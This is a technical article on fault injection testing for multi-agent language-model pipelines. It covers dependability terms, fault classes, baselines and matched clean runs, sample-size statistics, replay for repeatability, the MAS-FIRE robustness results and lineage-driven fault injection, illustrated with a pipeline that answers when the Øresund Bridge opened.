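# Fault injection testing for pipelines of language-model agents

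## Faults, failures and agent pipelines

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault at a chosen place in a system to see what happens. Engineers have long used it on computer hardware and on distributed systems, which are groups of machines that work together by exchanging messages. Researchers have begun to use it on agent pipelines.

An agent pipeline is a group of language-model agents that pass messages and call tools to finish one task. A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when the software around it acts on its output, for example by running a web search or forwarding a message to another agent. Each agent has its own prompt, the standing instructions that give it a role, and its own context, which is all the text the model receives at a given step. Each agent reads what the previous one wrote, so a mistake can pass through the whole pipeline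 even when every message is well written.

One example is a pipeline of six agents that answers factual questions. A user asks what year the Øresund Bridge between Denmark and Sweden opened to traffic. A planner turns the request into a research question and sends it to three researchers, A, B and C. Each searches the web separately and reports a claim to a verifier. The verifier passes any claim that at least two researchers make, and a writer turns the passed claims into an answer. The right answer is 2000, but builders finished the bridge in August 1999, so a careless web author or reader can easily mistake 1999 for the opening year.

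### Fault, error and failure

People use "fault", "error" and "failure" almost interchangeably. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines each separately. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

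Suppose researcher B opens a web page that wrongly gives 1999 as the opening year. The page is the fault. Once "opened in 1999" is in B's context, the pipeline contains an error, though nobody outside could notice it yet. When B reports 1999, B has failed as a component, and its failure reaches the verifier as an external fault. The same sequence can then start again in the verifier, and Avižienis and colleagues describe propagation between components in general this way.

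A fault can also cause an error and a component failure without making the whole pipeline fail. If A and C report 2000, the verifier drops the single report of 1999 and the user gets the right year. If C had opened the same page as the agent that reported 1999, that answer would have received two votes and passed.

Some faults lie dormant until a particular input activates them. For example, a verifier might be prompted to pass any claim that appears twice, when the prompt's author meant twice from different researchers. This does no harm until one researcher states the same claim twice in a report. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish solid faults, which engineers can reactivate at will, from elusive faults, which they cannot. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt may cause an agent to err in one run and not in another. Injection lets engineers introduce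 the same fault repeatedly, but the agent's response can still vary, so one run per fault reveals little.

Arlat, in *Dependable Computing and Assessment of Dependability*, puts the chain into a rough formula, which amounts to this:

P(failure) ≈ P(fault) × P(error | fault) × P(failure | error)

An injection experiment sets the first factor to one and measures the rest. Adding agents for reliability raises the first factor, because three researchers and a verifier have more places for a fault than a single agent does. As with the redundant hardware Arlat discusses, the larger system is more reliable only if the last factor, the chance that an error gets through to the user, falls enough to offset the extra faults.

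Avižienis and colleagues call a failure signaled if the system detects it and raises a warning, and unsignaled otherwise. If a pipeline confidently gives the wrong answer "1999" and every entry in its log reads "success", the failure is unsignaled. "Silent failure" is a handier name for a run that ends with a wrong result although no step reported an error, but Avižienis and colleagues use that term for a system that delivers nothing at all.

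### Fault classes, from crash to Byzantine

Engineers classify component failures by how much the rest of the system can still assume about the failed component. A component's failure is a fault for the system around it, so the same classes describe both an agent's failure modes and a pipeline's faults.

| Class | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Stops, and sends nothing more | The process running researcher C dies after the planner's message arrives |
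| Omission | Keeps running, but some message to or from it disappears | C finds the year and reports it; the report never reaches the verifier |
| Timing | Sends the right message too early or too late | C's report arrives after the verifier has counted |
| Byzantine | Anything at all, lies and contradictions included | C reports 1999; or the planner asks A about the opening and B about the end of building work |

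Videla (2013), in *Failure modes in distributed systems*, nests these classes. A crash is an omission of every message from some moment on, an omission is a delay that never ends, and an agent that may do anything may also be late. A system that withstands every behaviour in one class therefore withstands the milder classes. Videla also lists fail-stop, a class milder than the crash, in which the other components know that the component has stopped. The verifier in the example, however, cannot tell a crashed researcher from a slow one while it waits for C.

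Omissions are awkward for a similar reason. Decentralized Thoughts (2024), a blog on distributed computing, separates send omissions from receive omissions and stresses that in both cases the affected party does not know anything went missing. This is why C's own record shows the job as finished.

The nesting of fault classes holds for whole classes, whereas an experiment injects one behaviour at a time. Passing a test with one Byzantine fault therefore does not justify skipping tests for milder faults. For example, if a pipeline outvotes a researcher agent that falsely answers 1999, the test shows that it withstands that false answer from that researcher to that verifier, but not that it tolerates Byzantine agents in general.

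In the wider sense of the term, a Byzantine failure can be any behaviour, intentional or not. Avižienis and colleagues use the term only for inconsistent failures, in which different users of a service see different results. The wider sense is more useful for agents, and it includes hallucinations, which are fluent false statements that a model makes up. Hallucinations are among the most ordinary mistakes of language models, but they belong to the class that engineers of older systems reserved for the worst case. Monitoring for dead processes or late messages will not catch them, because the error is in the content.

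### Safety and liveness

To say whether a pipeline has survived a fault, a tester needs to state what should have stayed true. Two kinds of requirement come up, and Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the now familiar account of them, building on work by Leslie Lamport from 1977. A safety property rules out some "bad thing". A liveness property demands that some "good thing" eventually happens. (Safety in this sense has nothing to do with physical danger.)

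In the pipeline, "the verifier never passes a claim that fewer than two researchers made" is a safety property, and "every question eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property.

In the exact definitions, an execution is an infinite sequence of states, and a property P is a set of such sequences. Here σ and β are whole executions, σᵢ is the first i states of σ, and α is any finite beginning of an execution.

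- P is a safety property if, for every σ outside P, there is some i such that σᵢβ is outside P for every β.
- P is a liveness property if, for every α, there is some β such that αβ is in P.

When an execution violates a safety property, there is an identifiable point after which nothing can repair the violation. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite execution, because the required event may happen later. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the pipeline answers correctly" combines "it never gives a wrong answer" and "it eventually gives an answer".

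A test can catch a safety violation, such as the verifier passing a claim with only one vote, but no finite test can catch a liveness violation, because an answer that has not arrived after ten minutes might still arrive later. Testers therefore set a deadline, since "an answer arrives within ten minutes" is a safety property that a test can check with a clock.

The two also conflict. A verifier that rejects every claim never passes a false one. If A, B and C report three different years, the two-vote rule holds back all three. This protects the user from a wrong year but leaves the writer with nothing to write. The designer should decide before the test whether "no confirmed answer" counts as the good thing or as its absence.

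### From circuit pins to live services

The first tools injected faults with electricity. In *Fault injection for dependability validation*, Arlat, Aguera and colleagues (1990) injected physical faults into prototypes to check whether a computer system's fault-tolerance mechanisms worked. Their tool, MESSALINE, acted on the pins of circuits. They tried it on part of a computerised interlocking system for railway control and on the communication system of Delta-4, a European research project. According to *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, 1997), MESSALINE could work on up to 32 injection points at once, and a device at each point sensed whether the fault had become active and produced an error. Without this information, an experimenter cannot tell whether the system tolerated a fault or the fault never became active.

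This work made fault injection a form of measurement. Arlat describes a series of injection experiments in terms of four sets: the faults, the system's activity during the experiments, the readouts that the experimenter collects, and the measures computed from those readouts. The activity matters because it determines which faults are activated. For example, an error in a page about the Øresund Bridge won't affect the answer to a question about Portugal.

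Other groups exposed chips to heavy-ion radiation or electromagnetic fields. Hsueh and colleagues describe a comparison of these two methods with pin-level injection on MARS, a fault-tolerant system from Vienna. The three methods produced different types of error. Pin-level injection was better at exercising error detection outside the processor, while the other two suited the detection mechanisms in software. The injection point therefore partly determines which defence the experiment tests.

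Software-implemented injection came next. A program alters memory, registers or messages to imitate the effects of a fault. Hsueh and colleagues note that this method needs no expensive equipment and can target applications and operating systems, which hardware tools could hardly do. Researchers used one such tool, Doctor, from the University of Michigan, to inject communication faults and study intermittent message losses between neighbouring nodes. However, software cannot inject faults into every location, and the added code may itself disturb the system under test.

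Netflix took fault injection from the laboratory to its live service. Its program Chaos Monkey randomly shuts down virtual machines that host live services, and does so during working hours so that engineers are available if something breaks. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes how this practice grew into a discipline. Later exercises made requests between services fail or simulated the loss of an entire region of Amazon's cloud.

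Chaos engineering starts from a steady state, the measurable normal behaviour that engineers expect to continue despite a fault. Netflix's main measure was the number of users who start a video each second. Basiri and colleagues give the example of the bookmark service, which remembers where a viewer stopped watching. Engineers would make all bookmark requests fail for a small experimental group, leave a control group alone, and predict that both groups start videos at about the same rate. A difference between the groups would reveal a weakness. Basiri and colleagues also recommend basing faults on real events, experimenting in production, and automating the experiments so that they keep running as the system changes. The 2019 version of *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, an online statement of the method, adds that experimenters must limit the harm to customers.

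Research on agents adds faults made of language. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, calls fault injection standard practice for distributed systems and new for language-model agents. He singles out MAS-FIRE, a framework from February 2026 that injects 15 kinds of fault into three multi-agent systems running GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. It injects them by changing prompts, rewriting responses and interfering with message routing. Rewriting a response resembles forcing a voltage onto a pin, except that the next component may flag the change, contradict it or produce fabricated content.

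### How far the comparison with distributed systems holds

Borrowing these methods makes sense only if agent pipelines resemble the systems for which engineers devised them. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, published in March, argue that they do, on the strength of four shared properties:

- Independence: each agent works from its own local context and sees only part of the overall state. Researcher A does not know what B has found.
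- Communication: agents coordinate by exchanging messages.
- Concurrency: several agents work at the same time, so one may act on stale information or overwrite another's work.
- Fallibility: agents hallucinate, stall or produce wrong output, much as machines crash or return corrupted results.

Mieczkowski and colleagues use the first property to mean that agents have separate memory, as machines in a distributed system do, not that agents fail independently in the statistical sense. Every team in their experiments consisted of copies of a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2), and three copies of one model can all misread the same sentence even though each has a separate context.

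Mieczkowski and colleagues concede two mismatches. Agents write to each other in natural language, which is open to interpretation, whereas machines follow a formally specified protocol. The older theory also often assumes well-defined ways of failing, but the failures of language models can be semantic and probabilistic, such as a well-formed message that has the wrong meaning only on some runs. They think the mismatches make the comparison more useful, since a departure from the theory shows where new theory is needed. This is reasonable, but somebody has to notice the departure, and ordinary monitoring misses semantic failures. Their evidence comes from coding tasks and concerns speed, cost and coordination, and they left fault tolerance to future work.

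Fault injection for agents borrows from three bodies of work, and each leans on an assumption that a pipeline may break.

Chaos engineering assumes that any fault that matters will change the steady-state measure. When a film fails to start, for example, Netflix's count of started streams drops. But a pipeline that gives every user the wrong year still produces as many answers per minute as before, so counting answers would not reveal the fault.

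Byzantine quorum theory gives the number of agents that must agree to settle a decision when some of them lie. It assumes that faulty agents can do anything, but that correct ones follow the protocol exactly. The two-vote rule is a small quorum of this kind. However, a language model receives its protocol as instructions in English, which it may not follow exactly. Even when no faults are injected, a verifier may pass a claim with only one vote because the report sounded authoritative.

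The third is the analysis of correlated failures, which measures how far a real group departs from independent failure. Redundancy relies on that independence. Arlat notes that identical channels are enough against physical faults, because hardware components are likely to fail independently, but that design faults and attacks require channels of different design. Researchers A, B and C are identical channels if they share a model and a prompt. When two of them report 1999, the verifier counts two votes, but the count doesn't show whether the second vote added any information.

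## Setting a baseline against which a fault can be judged

A chaos experiment is an attempt to disprove the steady-state hypothesis, the prediction that the steady state will survive a chosen fault. *Principles of Chaos Engineering* recommends measuring the system's output rather than its internal behaviour. According to Basiri and colleagues, the method also assumes that complex systems behave regularly enough to predict. For example, Netflix's count of started streams varies slowly and predictably over a day, and its engineers have learned to recognise an ordinary dip.

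For the Øresund pipeline, a hypothesis might be that it still answers correctly about as often as before, and within ten minutes, when one researcher's report goes missing. This is harder to test than Netflix's prediction, because the same question can produce a different run each time, and a run can finish normally with a wrong answer.

### Variation without a fault

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, February 2026) measured how much identical runs differ by running coding agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The agents used Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2. Depending on the set-up, the best and worst of the ten success rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A tester who compared one clean pass through the benchmark with one faulted pass could therefore see the success rate fall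 by several points even if the fault had no effect.

Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token (a word or piece of a word), and at zero the model should always pick the most likely one. In one pair of Qwen3-32B runs at temperature zero, the reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. The model then proposed to "search for" a piece of code in one run and to "check" the source in the other. In the first run it looked in a single file and failed, while in the second it searched a whole directory and succeeded.

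These models are weaker than today's best, but the problem also appears in newer ones. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (October 2026), Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues gave agents four scientific tasks and ran every configuration five times with three sizes of Qwen3.5. In 42% of task-configuration pairs, the agent finished in some runs but not others.

A steady average can hide variation in individual tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five identical runs of the model GLM-5.1 with a mean quality score of 67.28 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.94. Yet 16 of the 32 test scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others. To tell whether a fault broke a particular task, a tester needs that task's results from runs without injected faults.

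### Choosing the measure

A pipeline's completion rate is a poor measure of how well it works. In one of Wiedmann and colleagues' tasks, agents had to estimate the redshift of galaxies. About 76% of runs submitted an answer in time, but more than half of those answers failed to beat a trivial answer by a set margin. When the small and medium models were given more time, a larger share of their runs finished, but the average score of the finished runs fell.

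| Measure | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | A wrong answer or a wrong final state | Lucky answers; harmful extra actions |
| Evidence check | A right answer without the required support | Evidence that is present but false |
| Cost | Retries, loops and repeated work | Cheap wrong answers |
| Time | Delays and stalls | Quick wrong answers |

Task success is the natural main measure, but it is only as reliable as the check used to determine it. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), a test suite for tool-using agents, checks the state of a simulated world after each run. In one travel task, a run passes if there is a confirmed booking of the cheapest flight in Bob's name. This avoids using another language model to judge the run, but a run that also booked Bob a second flight would pass.

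Runs that reach the same decision can still take different actions. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4 three times on each of 50 invented data problems. The three runs reached the same decision on 84% of the problems but called the same sequence of tools on only 26%. For a record with a negative trade price, all three runs decided to quarantine it, but only one called the tool that alerts a human. The test software filled in a default decision whenever it could not read one from the agent's reply, so an unreadable reply could count as agreement.

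An evidence check tests whether the deciding agent received what it needed to justify its answer. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, a study of communication faults, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a run whose answer matched the reference even though the message to the verifier had lost three required pieces of evidence. They counted the run as a failure. A check of the answer alone would have counted it as a success, so the tester has to decide which rule to use before seeing the results.

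Cost and time work better as supporting measures. Netflix's engineers, for example, watch processor load and may stop an experiment early if it looks wrong, but they do not build the hypothesis on it. A fault can also lower cost. If researcher C crashes, the pipeline saves the cost of C's work but loses its spare vote.

### Matched clean runs

A tester can run a pipeline on the same question twice, once with the fault and once without, whereas Netflix has to compare two groups of viewers because it cannot observe one viewer under both conditions at the same time. Zhou and colleagues ran such paired tests with 100 tasks, three topologies, three model configurations and three repetitions, matching each faulted run to a clean run with the same task, topology, model and repetition number.

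Both runs pass their messages through an interceptor, a piece of code between sender and receiver. The interceptor drops or alters the chosen message in the faulted run and passes every message on unchanged in the clean run. If the clean run bypassed the interceptor, any delay or reformatting the interceptor caused would look like an effect of the fault. To avoid other differences between the runs, the tester should also reset files and databases before each one, and do the two runs close together in time in case the provider updates the model.

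Matching a clean run to a faulted run by repetition number is meaningful only if the two share a random seed or a recorded beginning. Otherwise, the third clean run is no more similar to the third faulted run than to the first faulted run.

A scheduled fault may also never happen. If the planner crashes before C reports, the interceptor has no report to drop. Zhou and colleagues compared what the sender produced with what the receiver got, and found that 15,882 of 16,200 scheduled faults had reached their target. They excluded the other 318 runs because the fault could not have affected their outcome. When comparing plain success rates, the tester should also drop clean runs that ended before C reported. Otherwise, early crashes lower the success rate of only the clean group, and the fault looks milder than it is.

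### Clean-conditional loss

A faulted run may fail on a question that the pipeline would have got wrong anyway. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculate the clean-conditional loss, which considers only pairs whose clean run succeeded and whose fault reached its target:

loss = (faulted runs that fail although the matched clean run succeeded) / (all faulted runs whose matched clean run succeeded)

Suppose a tester drops C's report on 100 questions, with these invented results:

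| | Faulted run succeeds | Faulted run fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run succeeds | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Clean run fails | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Of the 80 questions that succeeded without the fault, 16 failed with it, a loss of 20%. The failure rate under the fault is 30%, but that includes 14 questions that failed in both runs. The success rate fell by only ten points, from 80% to 70%, because six questions succeeded only in the faulted run. The loss formula ignores those six, so a report should also give the fall in success rate.

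Even if a fault has no effect, a pipeline will fail some questions that it passed on its first clean run. If it has an independent 80% chance of success on every run of every question, 20% of its second runs will fail after a successful first. Running each question clean a second time measures this background loss. Suppose a pipeline passes 80 questions on the first clean run, then fails 16 of them with the fault and 8 of them on a second clean run. The loss with the fault is 20%, but ordinary variation produces a loss of 10%, so only the other 10 percentage points are evidence that the fault did harm.

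### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the tester wants to detect a fall in the success rate from 80% to 70%. The usual standard is a two-sided 5% test with 80% power. This test has a 5% chance of declaring a difference when none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. These choices give the constants 1.96 and 0.84 below.

If clean and faulted runs use separate sets of questions, each set needs

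n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 290

That makes about 580 runs in all. With matched pairs, only the pairs with different outcomes carry information about the fall. Let b be the share that succeed only when clean and c the share that succeed only when faulted. The number of pairs is then

n = [1.96 √(b + c) + 0.84 √(b + c − (b − c)²)]² / (b − c)²

In the table, b is 16% and c is 6%, so the tester needs about 170 pairs, or 340 runs. Matching reduces the number of runs because both runs in a pair tend to succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. If paired runs were no more alike than random runs, b would be 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% and c would be 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%. The tester would then need about 296 pairs and would gain nothing from matching.

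Detecting smaller effects takes far more runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical variation they saw, detecting a two-point difference takes nine passes through the benchmark for each agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36.

A test that detects no fall does not show that the pipeline tolerates the fault. With 30 pairs like those in the table, a test would usually miss a fall of ten points. To claim tolerance, the tester should set the largest acceptable fall in advance and check that the confidence interval rules out a larger one.

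### Repetitions of one task

The calculation above assumes 170 different questions. Running 17 questions ten times each also produces 170 pairs, but they contain less information, because a question that is easy on the first run is probably easy on the tenth.

In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt with one of the two agent programs. If every task had had that same chance of success, only about 0.5% would have been solved five times in a row. The actual figure was 15.5%, because successes were concentrated in the easier tasks.

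Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measure such likeness with the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation that lies between tasks rather than between repetitions of one task. If a tester repeats each task m times and the correlation is ρ, the results are worth roughly

total number of results / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For matched runs, the relevant ρ is that of the differences between partners. If it were 0.2, the 170 pairs from 17 questions would be worth about 61 pairs from separate questions.

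Resampling by task gives a confidence interval that accounts for repeated runs of the same task, without a formula. From 100 tasks, a program draws 100 at random, allowing repeats, and includes every run of each task it draws. It then recalculates the loss and repeats the process. Zhou and colleagues used 10,000 repetitions. The middle 95% of the recalculated losses gives the confidence interval. Drawing individual runs instead would treat three runs of one task as three separate tasks and make the interval too narrow. Resampling by task also exposes results that depend on one or two tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison in which one configuration led by 0.054 overall, while a single task gave it an advantage of 0.300.

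Repeated runs are still useful for measuring consistency, which *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser et al., 2026) treats as separate from capability. ReliabilityBench measures consistency with pass^k, the probability that all k runs of a task succeed. If c of m runs of a task succeeded, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all m. With four successes in five runs, the estimated pass^2 is 6/10, or 60%.

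Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both far behind current models, on 20 tasks, running each task twice (k = 2). The suite also rewords tasks and injects tool faults, but the consistency figures by domain come from runs without faults. Scheduling tasks succeeded every time. In customer support, 91.7% of single runs succeeded, and both runs succeeded in 83.3% of pairs. The corresponding figures were 87.5% and 75.0% in both travel and online shopping. If both figures in each domain come from the same pairs, the agent succeeded in the other run of every task it failed.

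This evidence is thin because two runs can barely distinguish an agent that fails one time in ten from one that fails one time in four. The percentages also do not fit the stated design. Gupta lists five tasks per domain, which makes ten runs at two per task, and no whole number of successes in ten runs gives 87.5%. Scores for different k are not comparable either. Khatchadourian gives the example of an agent that returns its usual decision 90% of the time and one other decision otherwise. It would return the same decision in all three of three runs on 73% of cases, but in all eight of eight runs on only 43%.

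### Making a run repeatable

The tester can also reduce the variation at its source. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, trace it to several layers of an agent system, which need different controls. Fixing the seed, the number that starts a random-number generator, makes the random choice of tokens repeatable as long as the model, its context and its settings stay the same. Reusing saved tool replies prevents changes in web pages and databases from affecting the test. When several agents work at once, a simulated scheduler can replace the real clock and network and deliver the reports of A, B and C in the same order every time.

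None of these gives control over the computers that run the model. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and the batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can change a result slightly and sometimes change which token the model chooses. In *Detent* (November 2026), Xin, Feng and colleagues changed only the load on a server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

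Those who run their own models can now remove this variation with little slowdown. In January 2026, *LLM-42* reported that a single request for repeatable output could cut a server's throughput by 56%. Xin and colleagues' system served Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B at 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, and seeded runs repeated exactly under different loads. Exact repetition may still depend on the hardware. *Deterministic Narrative Gravity* (2026) reports it on fixed local set-ups but not across different types of processor.

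Users of hosted models do not control the server. According to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), the output of hosted models varies even at temperature zero, and some frontier models may not accept a temperature setting. Its software therefore reports how often a replay takes the same action and does not guarantee an exact copy.

Replaying recorded replies avoids variation in the model's output between runs because the model is not called again. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) stores each model reply under a fingerprint of the entire request. During a replay, it returns the stored reply when the same request occurs, and in strict mode it stops at the first event that differs from the recording. *NovaFabric* (2026) also offers replay from stored replies, but does not guarantee that a live hosted model will give the same reply again.

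A fault, however, is supposed to change the run. Suppose the tester replays a recorded run and drops C's report. The verifier's request now contains two reports instead of three, so no stored reply matches it. If the replay returned the old reply anyway, the verifier's verdict would cover a report it never received. Khatchadourian therefore asks for an explicit rule for handling agent calls that are not in the recording.

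Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, tested what a replay misses when every reply comes from the recording. They took six recorded incidents, such as one in which a trading tool read a dollar amount as a number of shares, and made 192 small changes to the repaired tools. The full replay caught none of the changes because the tools' code never ran. When the tool and the model call after it ran live, the test caught 51, including every change that let the unsafe action through again. The agents had three steps and used simulated models, so the result concerns the replay method, not the behaviour of real models. Chronicle also stops if the program calls a recorded step more or fewer times than before, but it does not detect a change of order and cannot yet record parallel tool calls.

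For fault injection, the practical compromise is to replay a recorded run up to the injection point and then let the models and tools run live, several times with the fault and several times without. The runs in each pair are more alike because they share a beginning, so the tester needs fewer pairs. But each recording covers only one history. In Chawla and Koul's experiment, no test built from the recordings could detect 110 of the 192 changes, because the recorded input either never reached the changed code or led to the same decision despite the change. A tester therefore needs recordings of many different questions to measure how often the pipeline survives the loss of C's report.

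## Choosing which faults to inject and where

Detecting a ten-point fall in the success rate takes about 170 matched pairs of clean and faulty runs, so a tester cannot try every fault in every place. Testing fifteen kinds of fault in each of six agents takes 90 experiments. Even if all 90 share one set of clean runs, they need about 15,500 runs in total, without testing any combinations of faults.

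### Four injection points

| Injection point | Real faults it imitates | What it cannot imitate | Code to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and roles | Vague or conflicting instructions, overlapping roles | A fault that starts partway through a run | None, if the prompts sit in separate files |
| Model calls | Timeouts, cut-off replies, false statements | The reasoning behind a model's real mistake | One wrapper, if all agents reach the model through the same code |
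| Tool replies | Failed searches, empty results, wrong web pages | An agent misreading a correct page | One wrapper per tool, or one at a shared gateway |
| Messages between agents | Lost, repeated, misdirected or altered messages | A sender whose own context contains the false claim | Little with a central message router, much more if agents call each other directly |

The same false year can enter the Øresund pipeline at any of these points, but the defences against it differ. If C's prompt defines "opened" as "finished building", C will search carefully and report 1999 with good evidence. If the tester alters a web page in C's search results, C can still compare it with other pages. If the tester rewrites the model's reply after C has read its pages, the change bypasses that comparison. The false year is then in C's context, and C will probably repeat it if the verifier asks for confirmation.

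If the tester alters only the message to the verifier, C's context still contains the correct year, 2000. If the verifier then checks with C, it will get that year, so the pipeline may look more robust than it would be against a real mistake by C.

### Fifteen faults in three systems

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) defines eight faults that arise within an agent (the first four rows below) and seven that arise between agents.

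| Group | Faults | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Impossible plan; loss of critical information | Rewriting responses |
| Memory | Lost memory; context beyond the agent's capacity | Rewriting responses |
| Reasoning | Hallucination | Rewriting responses |
| Action | Wrong tool; wrong parameter value; badly formatted tool call | Rewriting responses |
| Configuration | Ambiguous role; blind trust in another agent | Changing agents' prompts |
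| Instruction | Conflicting requirements; vague wording | Changing the user's request |
| Communication | Message cycle; message storm; broadcast to unrelated agents | Rerouting or copying messages |

A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, wrote the faults that had to make sense in context, such as a plausible false fact. Ordinary code produced the other faults, for example by deleting early messages or sending one message several times.

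They tested three systems, each with GPT-5 and with DeepSeek-V3, both now well behind the best models. MetaGPT, a software team of agents that work in a fixed order and share a pool of messages, attempted 164 programming tasks. Table-Critic, a closed loop in which a judge checks the reasoning and sends errors back for correction, answered 400 questions about tables. In Camel, two agents in the roles of user and assistant attempted 251 tasks in a simulated web shop.

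The robustness score covers only the tasks the system solves without the fault, and is the share of those it still solves with the fault. If every fault reaches its target, the score equals one minus the clean-conditional loss. The table gives scores as percentages, first for GPT-5 and then for DeepSeek-V3.

| Fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible plan | 56 / 44 | over 89 / over 89 | not injected |
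| Ambiguous role | 32 / 24 | 79 / 91 | 61 / 70 |
| Blind trust | 0 / 0 | 6 / 71 | 0 / 0 |
| Conflicting requirements | 12 / 14 | 17 / 17 | 13 / 12 |
| Vague wording | 2 / 0 | 41 / 22 | 5 / 2 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that closed-loop designs neutralise over 40% of the faults that make linear workflows collapse. For example, the impossible plan stops all later work in MetaGPT, whereas Table-Critic can criticise and correct the plan. Table-Critic leads by about 45 points with DeepSeek-V3, but some of the gap may come from the tasks, because MetaGPT was writing programs and Table-Critic was reading tables. Testing the same system with and without a loop would be a fairer comparison.

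Each system also ran each task only once per condition. Camel solved 38% of its tasks with GPT-5 and no fault, so ordinary variation between runs may account for much of its 60 to 70% scores.

The low scores for instruction faults should also be interpreted with care. One injected change turns "Sort by revenue descending" into "Organize the data appropriately". No agent can reliably recover the original request from that. The best response is to ask the user, which some of the systems had no way to do. In another example, a shop offers 10% off orders over $100 but caps the discount at $5. Jia and colleagues treat this as a contradiction, although many programmers would apply the cap.

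The blind trust fault made GPT-5 less robust than DeepSeek-V3, reversing their usual order. In Table-Critic, the injected prompt told the judge to trust the answering agent unconditionally, and the injector then put errors into that agent's reasoning. GPT-5 followed the instruction and kept only 6% of its tasks, while DeepSeek-V3 often challenged the reasoning anyway and kept 71%. GPT-5 did better where obedience mattered less. Under the hallucination fault, MetaGPT kept 45% of its tasks with GPT-5 and 23% with DeepSeek-V3. A stronger model can therefore be less robust when the fault is in the instruction. Choosing a less obedient judge would be a poor fix, because it may also ignore good instructions. A check in ordinary code would be better, because no prompt can switch it off.

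Jia and colleagues sort the behaviour that kept systems working into four tiers:

- Mechanism: the system's structure helps, for instance through retries or a review loop.
- Rule: fixed code handles the fault, such as a filter for duplicate messages.
- Prompt: the wording of an agent's instructions keeps it in its role despite interference.
- Reasoning: the model notices a contradiction or works out missing information.

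MetaGPT's fixed filters dealt with every communication fault, and its scores stayed above 93%. The other two systems have no communication module, so nobody could inject those faults there. Hallucinations and flawed instructions got past the filters because they were well formed, which left reasoning as the main defence. Jia and colleagues report that the reasoning tier became active in every such run. However, the classification counts "Fails to notice instruction ambiguity" as an unsuccessful activation, so the agents did not necessarily notice every fault.

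### Working back from a good answer

MAS-FIRE tests one type of fault at a time. Some failures need several faults together, and each component that might fail doubles the number of combinations. *Lineage-driven Fault Injection* (Alvaro, Rosen and Hellerstein, 2015) avoids testing most of these combinations by starting from a successful run. It traces the run's lineage, meaning the messages and computations that led to the good outcome, and looks for faults that would have broken every route to that outcome.

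Suppose A, B and C all report 2000 in a clean run of the Øresund pipeline. The answer needs the planner (P), the verifier (V), the writer (W) and any two researchers, so it has three supports, one for each pair of researchers. Let each letter mean that the tester silences that agent for the whole run, with ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and". To prevent the answer, the tester has to break all three supports:

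(P ∨ V ∨ W ∨ A ∨ B) ∧ (P ∨ V ∨ W ∨ A ∨ C) ∧ (P ∨ V ∨ W ∨ B ∨ C)

This simplifies to

P ∨ V ∨ W ∨ (A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ C) ∨ (B ∧ C)

Six agents give 2⁶ − 1 = 63 possible sets of silenced agents. Sixty of them prevent the answer, so a tester who picked sets at random would break the pipeline nearly every time and learn little. Six of these sets are minimal: the planner alone, the verifier alone, the writer alone, or any two researchers. The other 54 each contain at least one of those six.

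The prototype, Molly, gives such a formula to a solver, runs the program with the faults the solver returns, and checks the result. If the program still succeeds by another route, Molly uses the new run to look for more faults to try. It stops when it finds a violation or has no faults left to try. *Data-centric Programming for Distributed Systems* (Alvaro, 2015) reports that Molly found seven critical bugs in 14 fault-tolerant systems. For the other seven, it guaranteed that no such bug existed within set limits on the length of the run, the number of crashes and the period in which messages could be lost.

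A clean run may not reveal every route, because a system uses its fallbacks only when something breaks. Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues (2016), in *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*, ran into this problem when they adapted the method to Netflix. They disabled a cache that supplied the opening list of videos, and the application rebuilt the list from other services. This showed that their tool had to disable both the cache and part of the fallback. Testing this one kind of request by brute force would have taken roughly 2¹⁰⁰ experiments. They covered it in just under 200 and found 11 critical failures.

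The same could happen in the Øresund pipeline. If the verifier receives only one report and requests another search from the planner, silencing A and B may no longer prevent the answer. The tester would then have to look for a larger set.

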